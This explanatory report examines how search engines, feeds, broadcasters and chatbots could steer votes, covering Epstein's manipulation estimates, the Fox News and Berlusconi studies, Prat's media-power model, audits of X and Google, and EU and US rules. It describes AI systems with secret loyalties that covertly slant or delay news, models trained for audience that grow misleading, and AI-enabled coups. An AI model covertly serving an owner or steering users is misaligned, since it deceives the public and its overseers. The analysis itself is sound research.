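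Politicians who depend on a platform have a reason not to annoy its owner. Bilotta and colleagues estimate that when a politician's monthly share of blame tweets rose by one standard deviation, small donations rose by about 2.6% in a county with average Twitter use. Support for members of the House rose by 1 percentage point in the week after days on which they tweeted nothing but blame, and fell back within two weeks. These gains are modest, but an owner could take them away by quietly reducing a politician's reach. A senator drafting a privacy law may consider that risk even if the owner never mentions it.

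Google and Meta pay for lobbying with profits from ranking and advertising. Political spending doesn't require control over ranking, however. Elon Musk, who owns X, spent more than $250 million in 2024 supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans, according to campaign finance records, but his fortune came mainly from Tesla and SpaceX.

### How many votes could a biased ranking move?

In their 2015 study, Epstein and Robertson give a formula for the largest lead that a biased search engine could overturn in a race between two candidates:

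$$W = u \times i \times \text{MP}$$

Here $u$ is the share of voters who are undecided, $i$ is the share of them whom the biased results reach, and MP is the vote manipulation power.

Suppose undecided voters start evenly split, so that among every 100 who see the biased results, 50 already prefer the favoured candidate. In the large US online experiment, biased results increased that number by 37.1%. The same increase here would move about 18.5 people from the rival to the favoured candidate, creating a gap of about 37 votes. If 10% of voters are undecided and the results reach 80% of them, the margin shifts in the candidate's favour by 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.371 = 0.030 of all votes, or 3 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson note that nearly a quarter of national elections worldwide have a margin below 3%.

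The table repeats the calculation with smaller effects, always with 10% of voters undecided.

| Assumed effect | Share reached | Manipulation power | Margin gained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory effect in full | 80% | 37.1% | 3.0 |
| Effect on real voters in India | 80% | 7.2% | 0.6 |
| Only 14% of the laboratory effect survives | 80% | 5.2% | 0.4 |
| Effect on real voters in India, fewer reached | 40% | 7.2% | 0.3 |

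Manipulation power in India was 10.6% in a race with three candidates. The same 3.6-point rise in support would mean a manipulation power of 7.2% in a two-candidate race. The 14% is the experts' median guess about video advertisements, so it is only a rough guide to search results.

In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.24 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.63. Each of the smaller effects would have been enough to change the result in Georgia but not in Wisconsin.

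The share of voters reached is probably the most doubtful input. Epstein and Robertson set it to the share with internet access, but biased results affect only people who look up the candidates and read what they find. The formula also assumes that the results strongly favor one candidate, that the shift in opinion lasts until people vote, and that nothing else they read reverses it. Audits of real searches for American politicians have not found such one-sided results.

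Epstein's public claims go well beyond what the formula supports. In December 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024. If 8% of the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024 were undecided and reachable, that would be 12.4 million people, and the full laboratory effect would widen the margin by about 4.6 million votes. Even a shift of 6.4 million would need many more undecided voters or a much larger effect.

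Large trials cannot rule out shifts as small as those in the table. Allcott and colleagues found no detectable effect from removing political advertisements in 2020, but they could not rule out a change of up to 2.7 points in the gap between Biden and Trump. If only half of a state's voters used Facebook, a change that size among them would shift the statewide gap by about 1.4 points, more than Biden's lead in Georgia or Wisconsin.

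The trial's estimate of net votes for the advertising party, based on 24,546 Facebook users, was uncertain by about 2.2 points either way. Reducing that to 0.24 points would take about 84 times as many people, or roughly 2 million, because a confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. The trial is good evidence that advertising did not move votes by five or ten points, but weak evidence about whether it moved them by half a point, which can decide a close state.

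### Fox News, newspapers and Berlusconi

Historical cases give a better idea of whether slanted media can change election results. Fox News launched in the United States in October 1996, and cable companies signed deals with it at different times, so neighbouring towns often got the channel in different years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in similar towns without it.

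Before Fox News existed, the towns that later got it had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than other towns, so the channel is the most likely cause of their larger shift afterwards. About 35% of households could watch it in 2000, so its national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or around 200,000 votes. That was very small compared with the overall swing to the Republicans, but probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

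DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate a persuasion rate of 3% to 8% of non-Republican viewers if a viewer is anyone who had watched in the past week. The estimate rises to 11% to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count as viewers. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which is consistent with competing channels limiting each other's influence.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the rough size of the effect in 2000 with different data and found that it grew until 2008, as the channel gained viewers and became more conservative. By their estimates, which Kurczy (2018) reports in *Who Controls the Votes?*, Fox News added 3.59 points to the Republican share in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. These figures are much larger than the earlier ones and depend more on a model of viewer behavior. Martin and Yurukoglu also found that a more centrist Fox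 News would have had more viewers. The owner may have given up some audience for political reasons, though a small, loyal audience can be worth more to a cable channel than a larger, less loyal one.

Prat notes in *Media Power* (2015) that the independent channel NTV affected votes in Russia more strongly than Fox News did in America. But a study of American newspapers from 1869 to 2004 ruled out even moderate effects on party vote shares when a partisan paper opened or closed.

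Italy's Silvio Berlusconi owned the country's main private television channels and became prime minister in 1994. Prat cites research by Durante and Knight, who found that coverage on the state channels changed suddenly and significantly when Berlusconi came to power. Only a minority of viewers switched to other channels. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Pinotti and Tesei found that people who had received Berlusconi's private channels early, in the 1980s, were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, and that the effect lasted for five elections. The early programmes were entertainment, so slanted news cannot explain the result. An experiment lasting a few weeks would not detect this kind of influence.

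### When one company ranks for nearly everyone

Fox News was one channel among several. To estimate what a more dominant company could do, the economist Andrea Prat defines media power as the ability to get voters to elect someone they would reject if the reporting were unbiased. He measures it with attention shares. His paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, explains these using an invented country of 20 million people, where two television channels have 10 million viewers each. The first channel's viewers get no other news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources. Although the channels have equal ratings, the first holds 50% of the country's attention and the second about 19%.

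Suppose a company with attention share $a$ reports only news that favours its candidate, voters believe everything, and each voter remembers one news item. The rival would get a share $s$ of the vote if all reporting were unbiased. Now a voter remembers an item that favours the rival only if it comes from another source, so the rival's share falls to $(1-a)s$. The company's candidate wins if this is below one half, which is true for any $s$ up to $1/(2(1-a))$. At that limit, the rival's lead under unbiased reporting, $2s - 1$, is

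$$\text{largest lead overturned} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

Prat calculates that News Corp, which then owned Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could have overturned a 22-point lead in 2012. This is an upper limit, because most voters don't believe everything they see or read. When he adjusted the model to fit the Fox News evidence, 91% of voters were immune, and News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. The last column of the table applies the same 91% immunity rate to other attention shares, using the simple formula.

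| Attention share | Largest lead overturned if all voters believe (points) | If 9% of voters do (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% (News Corp, 2012) | 22 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 43 | 2.8 |
| 50% | any | 4.7 |
| 90% | any | 8.8 |

A company that chose nearly everyone's news could overturn a lead of almost 9 points even if only one voter in eleven could be persuaded. No company has that much of the public's attention yet. In Kennedy and Prat's (2019) comparison of 36 countries, based on a 2017 survey, Facebook ranked second in the United States, with about half of News Corp's 11.6 points. Those figures predate AI summaries and chatbots, and they count Facebook as one source among many even though it ranks articles from other sources.

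A ranking company's slant is harder to spot than a broadcaster's, because anyone can watch Fox News and complain about it, but nobody can see everyone else's search results. The company can also show the slant only to undecided voters. But a search engine or feed can only promote or bury what other people have written, so it needs favourable material that already exists, whereas a chatbot can write its own.

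Concentration also makes media easier for governments to control. In Prat's model, a politician who wants to bury a scandal must compensate every outlet for the story it gives up. If a scoop is worth $1 million and ten outlets have it, silence costs $10 million. If one company decides whether anybody sees the story, the politician needs only one deal. Prat cites evidence that such deals happen, including detailed records of payments to Peruvian television networks and newspapers under President Alberto Fujimori. National leaders average over ten years in office where a few newspapers have most of the readers, compared with about five elsewhere, but leaders who last may themselves cause the concentration.

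### Capacity, motive and use

The arithmetic so far covers only what a company could do. Finding out whether its owner wants to do it, or whether it has happened, requires separate evidence. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, posts there often and openly supports politicians, so researchers have looked for signs that its ranking favours him.

The evidence is strongest for Musk's own posts. Milli and colleagues found that in February 2023 Twitter's ranked feed amplified his account more than any other, by a wide margin. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found that views of his posts jumped between 13 and 16 February, while views of Biden's did not. People who saw Musk's posts were no more likely than before to react to them, so greater interest probably does not explain the rise.

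The news site Platformer reported at the time that engineers had added code to boost Musk's posts after a Biden post about the Super Bowl got more views than his own. Musk called the article bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. When Twitter published some of its ranking code that March, readers found labels that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Engineers said they used the labels only for statistics, and the company removed them. The February jump coincides closely with the reported change, so a deliberate boost seems the most likely explanation.

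It is less clear whether the platform deliberately favoured Musk's side. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, left-leaning accounts lost exposure compared with neutral ones, while right-leaning accounts did not differ from neutral ones. An interaction with Musk had the largest positive effect, putting an account in the feeds of about 4 more users per 1,000. But a reply from Musk attracts attention by itself, so an algorithm that rewards engagement would show the account to more users even without code that favours him.

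*Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found that retweets of contentious accounts rose by 70% after Musk bought Twitter, while retweets of comparison accounts rose by 28%. Some users may have become more active because they liked the new owner. Before the purchase, Twitter's ranking already amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, according to a study by Huszár and colleagues described in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023). The conservative tilt in the later X feed experiment may therefore come from what people react to.

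X can point out that the ranking weights it now publishes contain nothing about politics, but those weights do not show what its software did in 2023.

Google has far more capacity, but there is much weaker evidence that it has used that capacity. In emails leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2018, employees discussed using "ephemeral experiences", such as search results, to change views of Trump's travel ban. This suggests that some staff had a motive, but Google said it had never carried out the ideas.

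Epstein and Flores say that their group's recordings of voters' screens revealed bias in 2020, and that Google removed it from results in Georgia after three senators sent a warning letter that November. They rely on the group's own ratings of bias and the timing of one change. The independent audits of candidate searches, which covered the 2018 elections and autumn 2020, reported no comparable bias.

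### AI and the concentration of power

Some researchers worry that AI could concentrate power far more than any television network has. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can limit them by refusing to cooperate. AI systems that can do this work would remove that limit. The paper lists persuasion among the abilities that could help a small group take over, along with weapons design, strategic planning and hacking.

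Another worry is secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its users but covertly serves one person. A widely used chatbot with such a loyalty could slant what voters read and what journalists and legislators learn when they use it for research. It might do the most damage by delaying or playing down news in the first hours of a crisis, when that person's opponents need to find out what is happening and organise. This wouldn't require changing anyone's political views, which the experiments suggest is difficult.

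*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar loss of control could happen without anyone plotting it. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to listen to them. These changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn money from AI could pay for favourable laws and also shape what people read, which might make people object less to those laws.

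Both arguments are about AI systems that are much more capable, and in charge of more, than the ones in the experiments. Existing evidence supports some of the steps, such as the effect of media ownership on votes, but not the size of the final outcome. The main question is whether control of information would be combined with control of money, administration and force. Control of information alone has usually moved elections by a few points at most.

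### Rivals, loyalties, leaks and exits

Rival persuaders partly cancel each other out. In Allcott and colleagues' trial, political advertisements were associated with 2.3 extra net votes for Biden per 100 Democratic users and 1.3 for Trump per 100 Republican users. Either figure could be due to chance. If both were right, an evenly divided electorate would move only about 0.5 points towards Biden, compared with 1.15 if only Democrats had advertised.

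Epstein and Flores object that a candidate can answer an opponent's advertisement but not a platform's bias. They are right that nobody can run a rival ranking inside Google, but a candidate can still reach people through television, other sites and volunteers. For opposing influences to cancel out, voters therefore need other sources of information, and Prat's research suggests that poorer and less educated people tend to have fewer.

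Party loyalty limits influence as well. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment on 23,377 users during the 2020 election. Cutting the content they saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including opinions of the candidates. But party loyalty doesn't limit influence in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and it does little to limit it in a local race or a vote on an obscure measure.

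Secret steering on a large platform also needs staff, who can leak it. The Google emails, the Platformer report and Meta's documents about scam advertisements all came from inside the companies. But leaks tend to come after the event, and this protection weakens if AI does more of the engineers' work, as Davidson and colleagues fear. Leaks may also fail to reveal accidental steering by a ranking system, since there may be no plan to leak.

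Finally, users can leave, but they have to notice the bias first, and few Italians changed channels when their news coverage changed. Those who leave are likely to disagree with the owner. The platform can still mobilise the remaining users to vote or donate, but it has fewer opponents to convert.

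## Can hidden steering be detected and limited?

Most users won't notice that a platform is steering them, so someone else has to look for it. An audit can show that a system's output leans one way, but usually not why it does or whether the lean changed anyone's mind.

### Two hundred identical browsers

One way to audit a search engine is to have software pose as its users. *The Matter of Chance* (Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa, 2021) used this method during the 2020 US presidential primaries. On 26 February, six days before the largest round of primaries, the researchers ran 200 automated browsers on 100 identical rented computers in Frankfurt. They divided the browsers among six search engines and had them all enter the same queries at the same time: "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders". The software cleared each browser's history and cookies after every search,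 so the search engines had almost no data for personalising the results.

To compare two lists of results, the researchers divided the number of results that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten that share five results contain 15 different results, so $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. The first ten "us elections" results on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the most similar pair of search engines, had roughly this value.

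Identical browsers also got different results from the same search engine at the same moment. A difference between two people's results is therefore not evidence of bias or personalisation, and an audit that uses one test browser per search engine could easily mistake this random variation for either.

About 8 of Yahoo's top 20 results for Sanders linked to outlets connected with his campaign, compared with 2 for Biden and 1 for Trump. Google's top results included the campaign websites of Biden and Trump but not that of Sanders. Urman and colleagues don't call either pattern a systematic bias, because they collected results on only one day.

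Test browsers with no history miss content that a system shows only to particular people. This audit also left out advertisements, and Yandex's bot defences blocked 13 of the 32 browsers during one search. Like most search audits, this one examined results but not the suggestions that appear as someone types. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (2026) describes these suggestions as underrepresented in research on bias.

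### Real users, advertisement archives and experiments

Browser extensions and donated data show what real people see, including personalised results. However, volunteers may differ from other users, extensions mostly miss phone use, and many participants in the X feed experiment did not even share their account names.

An audit also needs a definition of neutral. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, describes one audit that found Google searches for Republican candidates returned a higher share of negative articles than searches for Democrats. Another found that the news in Google's results leaned slightly left, but that Google's ranking had moved the average slightly to the right. Both findings could be correct. If most of the available articles lean left, a search engine can favour right-leaning ones and still show a left-leaning page.

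Advertisement archives are public databases of the advertisements a platform has shown, with details such as who paid. Their value depends on what platforms put into them. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports on an audit of Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election by the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory. Researchers searched the archives for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, although both companies say they don't sell political advertisements in the EU. On Google, which checks the identity of advertisers, they found one advertiser with 15 advertisements.

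Less than 1% of the advertisements on Meta were taken down while they were still running. In the 30 hours after the researchers met with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared, compared with a previous one-day record of about four. This kind of audit takes little labor, since two people did the project in about a month each. But searching for names misses advertisements that attack a policy without naming anyone, and the researchers could not get the data they needed from X.

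Only experiments can show what steering does to people. The largest ones, such as the 2020 feed experiments on Facebook, need the platform's agreement. Experiments with browser extensions test the researchers' own ranking, not the platform's.

### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to audit

Two auditors can run the same search and use a computer to count how many links their results share. Chatbot answers are harder to compare because the chatbot writes new text each time, and its answer may depend on the earlier conversation or on months of remembered chats. Outside the company, only the user sees that answer unless they share it.

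Judging slant is harder than counting links because judges can disagree widely, as the three LLMs did in Maier and colleagues' tests of shopping assistants.

Random variation hides small amounts of steering too. Suppose a chatbot names each of two equally good brands half the time, and its owner quietly raises one brand's share by $d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

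$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.4}{d}\right)^2$$

answers. If the share rises from 50% to 55%, $d$ is 0.05 and the auditor needs about 800. If the owner does this only to the 2% of users who are easiest to sway, the overall share rises by just 0.1 percentage points, and an auditor who samples users at random needs about 2 million.

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly can catch sudden changes in its answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed models through a whole campaign season. But an ordinary update could also change the answers. The FTC has no test that separates an honest mistake from deliberate steering, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*.

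### Warnings and alternating results

If an audit finds bias, warning users helps only partly. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested warnings on 3,600 people from 39 countries, 86% of them from the United States. Participants chose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates in Britain's 2015 election, before and after using the Kadoodle search engine.

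Three experiments each had 1,200 participants. In each, one third saw pages favouring Cameron ranked first, one third saw pages favouring Miliband ranked first, and one third saw results that alternated between the two. One experiment had no warnings. In another, a banner told people which candidate the ranking favoured. The third used the banner and also marked every result to show which candidate that page favoured.

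The table covers the 800 people in each experiment who saw a biased ranking. The last column, worked out from the published counts, is the favoured candidate's net gain as a share of those 800.

| Warning | Manipulation power | Switched to the favoured candidate | Switched away | Net gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 182 | 29 | 19.1 |
| Banner | 22.1% | 120 | 32 | 11.0 |
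| Banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% | 102 | 50 | 6.5 |

Even with the detailed warning, about a third of the effect remained. The warning seems to have worked partly by getting people to look further down the list, where they spent more time on pages that favoured the other candidate.

The few people who noticed the bias without a warning moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (67.9% against 36.8%). Epstein and colleagues suggest that those who noticed took the bias as a recommendation, reasoning that a candidate favoured even by the search results must be good. This pattern disappeared when people saw a banner warning about the bias.

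Only alternating the results prevented the effect. This is partly true by definition, because an alternating ranking favours neither candidate. People still changed their minds, though. In the experiment without warnings, 23% of the people who saw alternating results switched candidates, compared with 26% of those who saw biased ones. With alternating results, 52 people switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

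Epstein and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound because they used the most one-sided pages they could find and people who mostly had no strong opinions. They also knew exactly which way each ranking leaned. They propose a browser extension that would detect bias automatically, but it would make mistakes, and a false warning would itself steer voters. An equal-time rule would require somebody to decide which sides count. Alternating results between two candidates is simple, but alternating between doctors and people who think vaccines cause autism would make search results worse.

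### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, requires labels that name the sponsor and public records of spending and targeting. It also limits how advertisers choose their audience. Fines can reach 6% of annual revenue, according to *У нас няма кой да глобява по новия регламент на ЕС* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

Meta and Google chose to stop selling political advertising in the EU. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). The European Commission answered in March 2026 that the law does not ban political advertising, and said it was examining the effects of the companies' decisions. HuffPost's *La UE confirma un examen a las plataformas digitales* reports that some members of the European Parliament suspect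 a pressure campaign. These members also complained that Google had taken down its public archive of political advertisements, including seven years of history.

The withdrawal may have helped parties that relied less on advertising. Who Targets Me, which monitors political advertising, reports in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that the AfD, a German far-right party, accounted for 2.75% of political advertising spending on the major platforms before the 2025 federal election, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The group thinks the disappearance of these advertisements probably helped shape the later state election in Saxony-Anhalt, but this is a guess, because any effect of such advertising on votes has been hard to detect. The loss of transparency is more certain, since anyone could look up a paid advertisement and its sponsor, whereas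 a paid influencer's post may not disclose that it is paid or who paid for it.

Enforcement has been patchy. A month before its April 2026 election, Bulgaria had not named an authority to impose the fines. Officials and interested groups discussed clearer rules and easier compliance on 4 November at the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

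### Feeds and manipulative AI in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user, assess risks such as harm to elections, keep an archive of advertisements, and give researchers access to public data.

The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was largely about whether outsiders could examine the platform. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), the Commission found that X had an inaccessible advertisement archive and had restricted researchers' access to data. It also found the blue "verified" checkmark deceptive. X sold the checkmark to anonymous subscribers and ranked their replies higher, which the Commission described as letting them "pay for reach".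 *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) notes that the Commission relied partly on evidence from civil society groups, so outside audits can lead to penalties.

The Commission has since turned to ranking. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports preliminary findings, announced on 6 November, that TikTok's feed pushes people towards more of the same content, such as videos about sadness or body image, even after they say they don't like it. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want. The findings concern users' wellbeing, not their politics, and TikTok can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

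Progress on advertising has been slower. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025. It covers only techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talks a gambler into taking out a payday loan could meet this test, but steering a reader to a different novel probably would not. Political steering is harder to classify, because shifting an election by half a point could change the government without significantly harming any one voter.

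### Undisclosed steering under US law

American law has no equivalent ban, but the FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which generally include advertisements disguised as independent advice. A company that promises to keep advertisers out of its chatbot's answers and then lets them in would also risk a deception case.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' output to pursue undisclosed ideological aims. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish it for comment. Under the proposal, companies could comply by clearly and repeatedly disclosing the aim, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026).

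The proposal is politically contentious. It follows an order by President Trump and says that federal law may override state laws such as Colorado's, which the FTC accuses of forcing companies to alter AI output for ideological reasons. An agency that decides which answers are ideological also gains some influence over what AI systems say.

The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, which Representative Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2026, would require chatbots and AI summaries to disclose any commercial deal that influenced an answer, including deals that kept a brand out of the answer. Users could ask whether a deal had affected any answer in the conversation, and companies would have to keep an internal register of such deals. People could sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or for their losses if those were greater.

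The bill covers deals with third parties, so a company could apparently still promote its own products without saying so. It also does not cover political steering that nobody pays for.

Recent cases against chatbot companies concern harms other than hidden steering. KIOS's *FTC accuses AI search engine of 'rampant consumer deception'* (2026) describes a complaint about hidden subscription charges. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that eight states allege ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, not that it favours sponsors.

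### What each remedy acts on

Disclosure tells users that a system is steering them. The 2017 warnings on search results worked fairly well, but "Sponsored" labels did little to reduce a chatbot's sales of promoted books. This is probably because a search list with a warning still includes pages that support the other side, while a labelled chatbot keeps arguing for one product. The main objection to disclosure is that companies can disclose only the steering they know about, and when a feed has drifted towards angry posts, for example, there is no sponsor to name.

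Letting users choose how content is ranked gives them some control over what the system maximises. But few people change default settings, and in one study, switching off X's ranked feed did not detectably change participants' views.

Separating advertisements from answers removes a sponsor's influence on the advice. OpenAI has promised this separation, but outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps the promise because chatbots are hard to audit. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) argues that companies must keep their commitments "consistently and verifiably" if they want people to pay for their services. Even a perfect separation would not stop a company from favouring its own products or politics.

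A legal duty of loyalty would limit the aims a company could pursue. Lawyers and trustees must already put a client's interests ahead of their own, and some legal scholars want the same rule for companies that hold people's data or advise them. The duty could cover steering that serves a company's owners as well as its sponsors, and a company could not satisfy it with small print. It can be hard to decide what loyalty requires, however. A judge could find it disloyal to recommend a flight at twice the price, but could not say which of two candidates a loyal chatbot would describe more warmly. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen also objected in 2019 that the duty would conflict with the one executives already owe to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and click more.

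With more competitors, each company could steer fewer people. The court-ordered remedies against Google are meant to increase competition, though they have barely begun to take effect. But competition does not make each company steer less. In El and Zou's simulations, training models to win an audience mostly produced more misleading content. Rivals that all sell advertisements also have similar reasons to favour sponsors.

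Outside access to data makes steering easier to catch. Most other remedies depend on this access, because a regulator can't enforce a label or a promise without a way to find violations. The strongest objection is privacy, since an auditor looking for steering aimed at vulnerable people would need to read their conversations with a chatbot, which may be their most private records. Inspectors could avoid some of this intrusion by examining company records instead, such as its instructions to the model, commercial deals and test results. Those records would expose a deliberate plan, but they might not reveal steering that a system had learned by itself.
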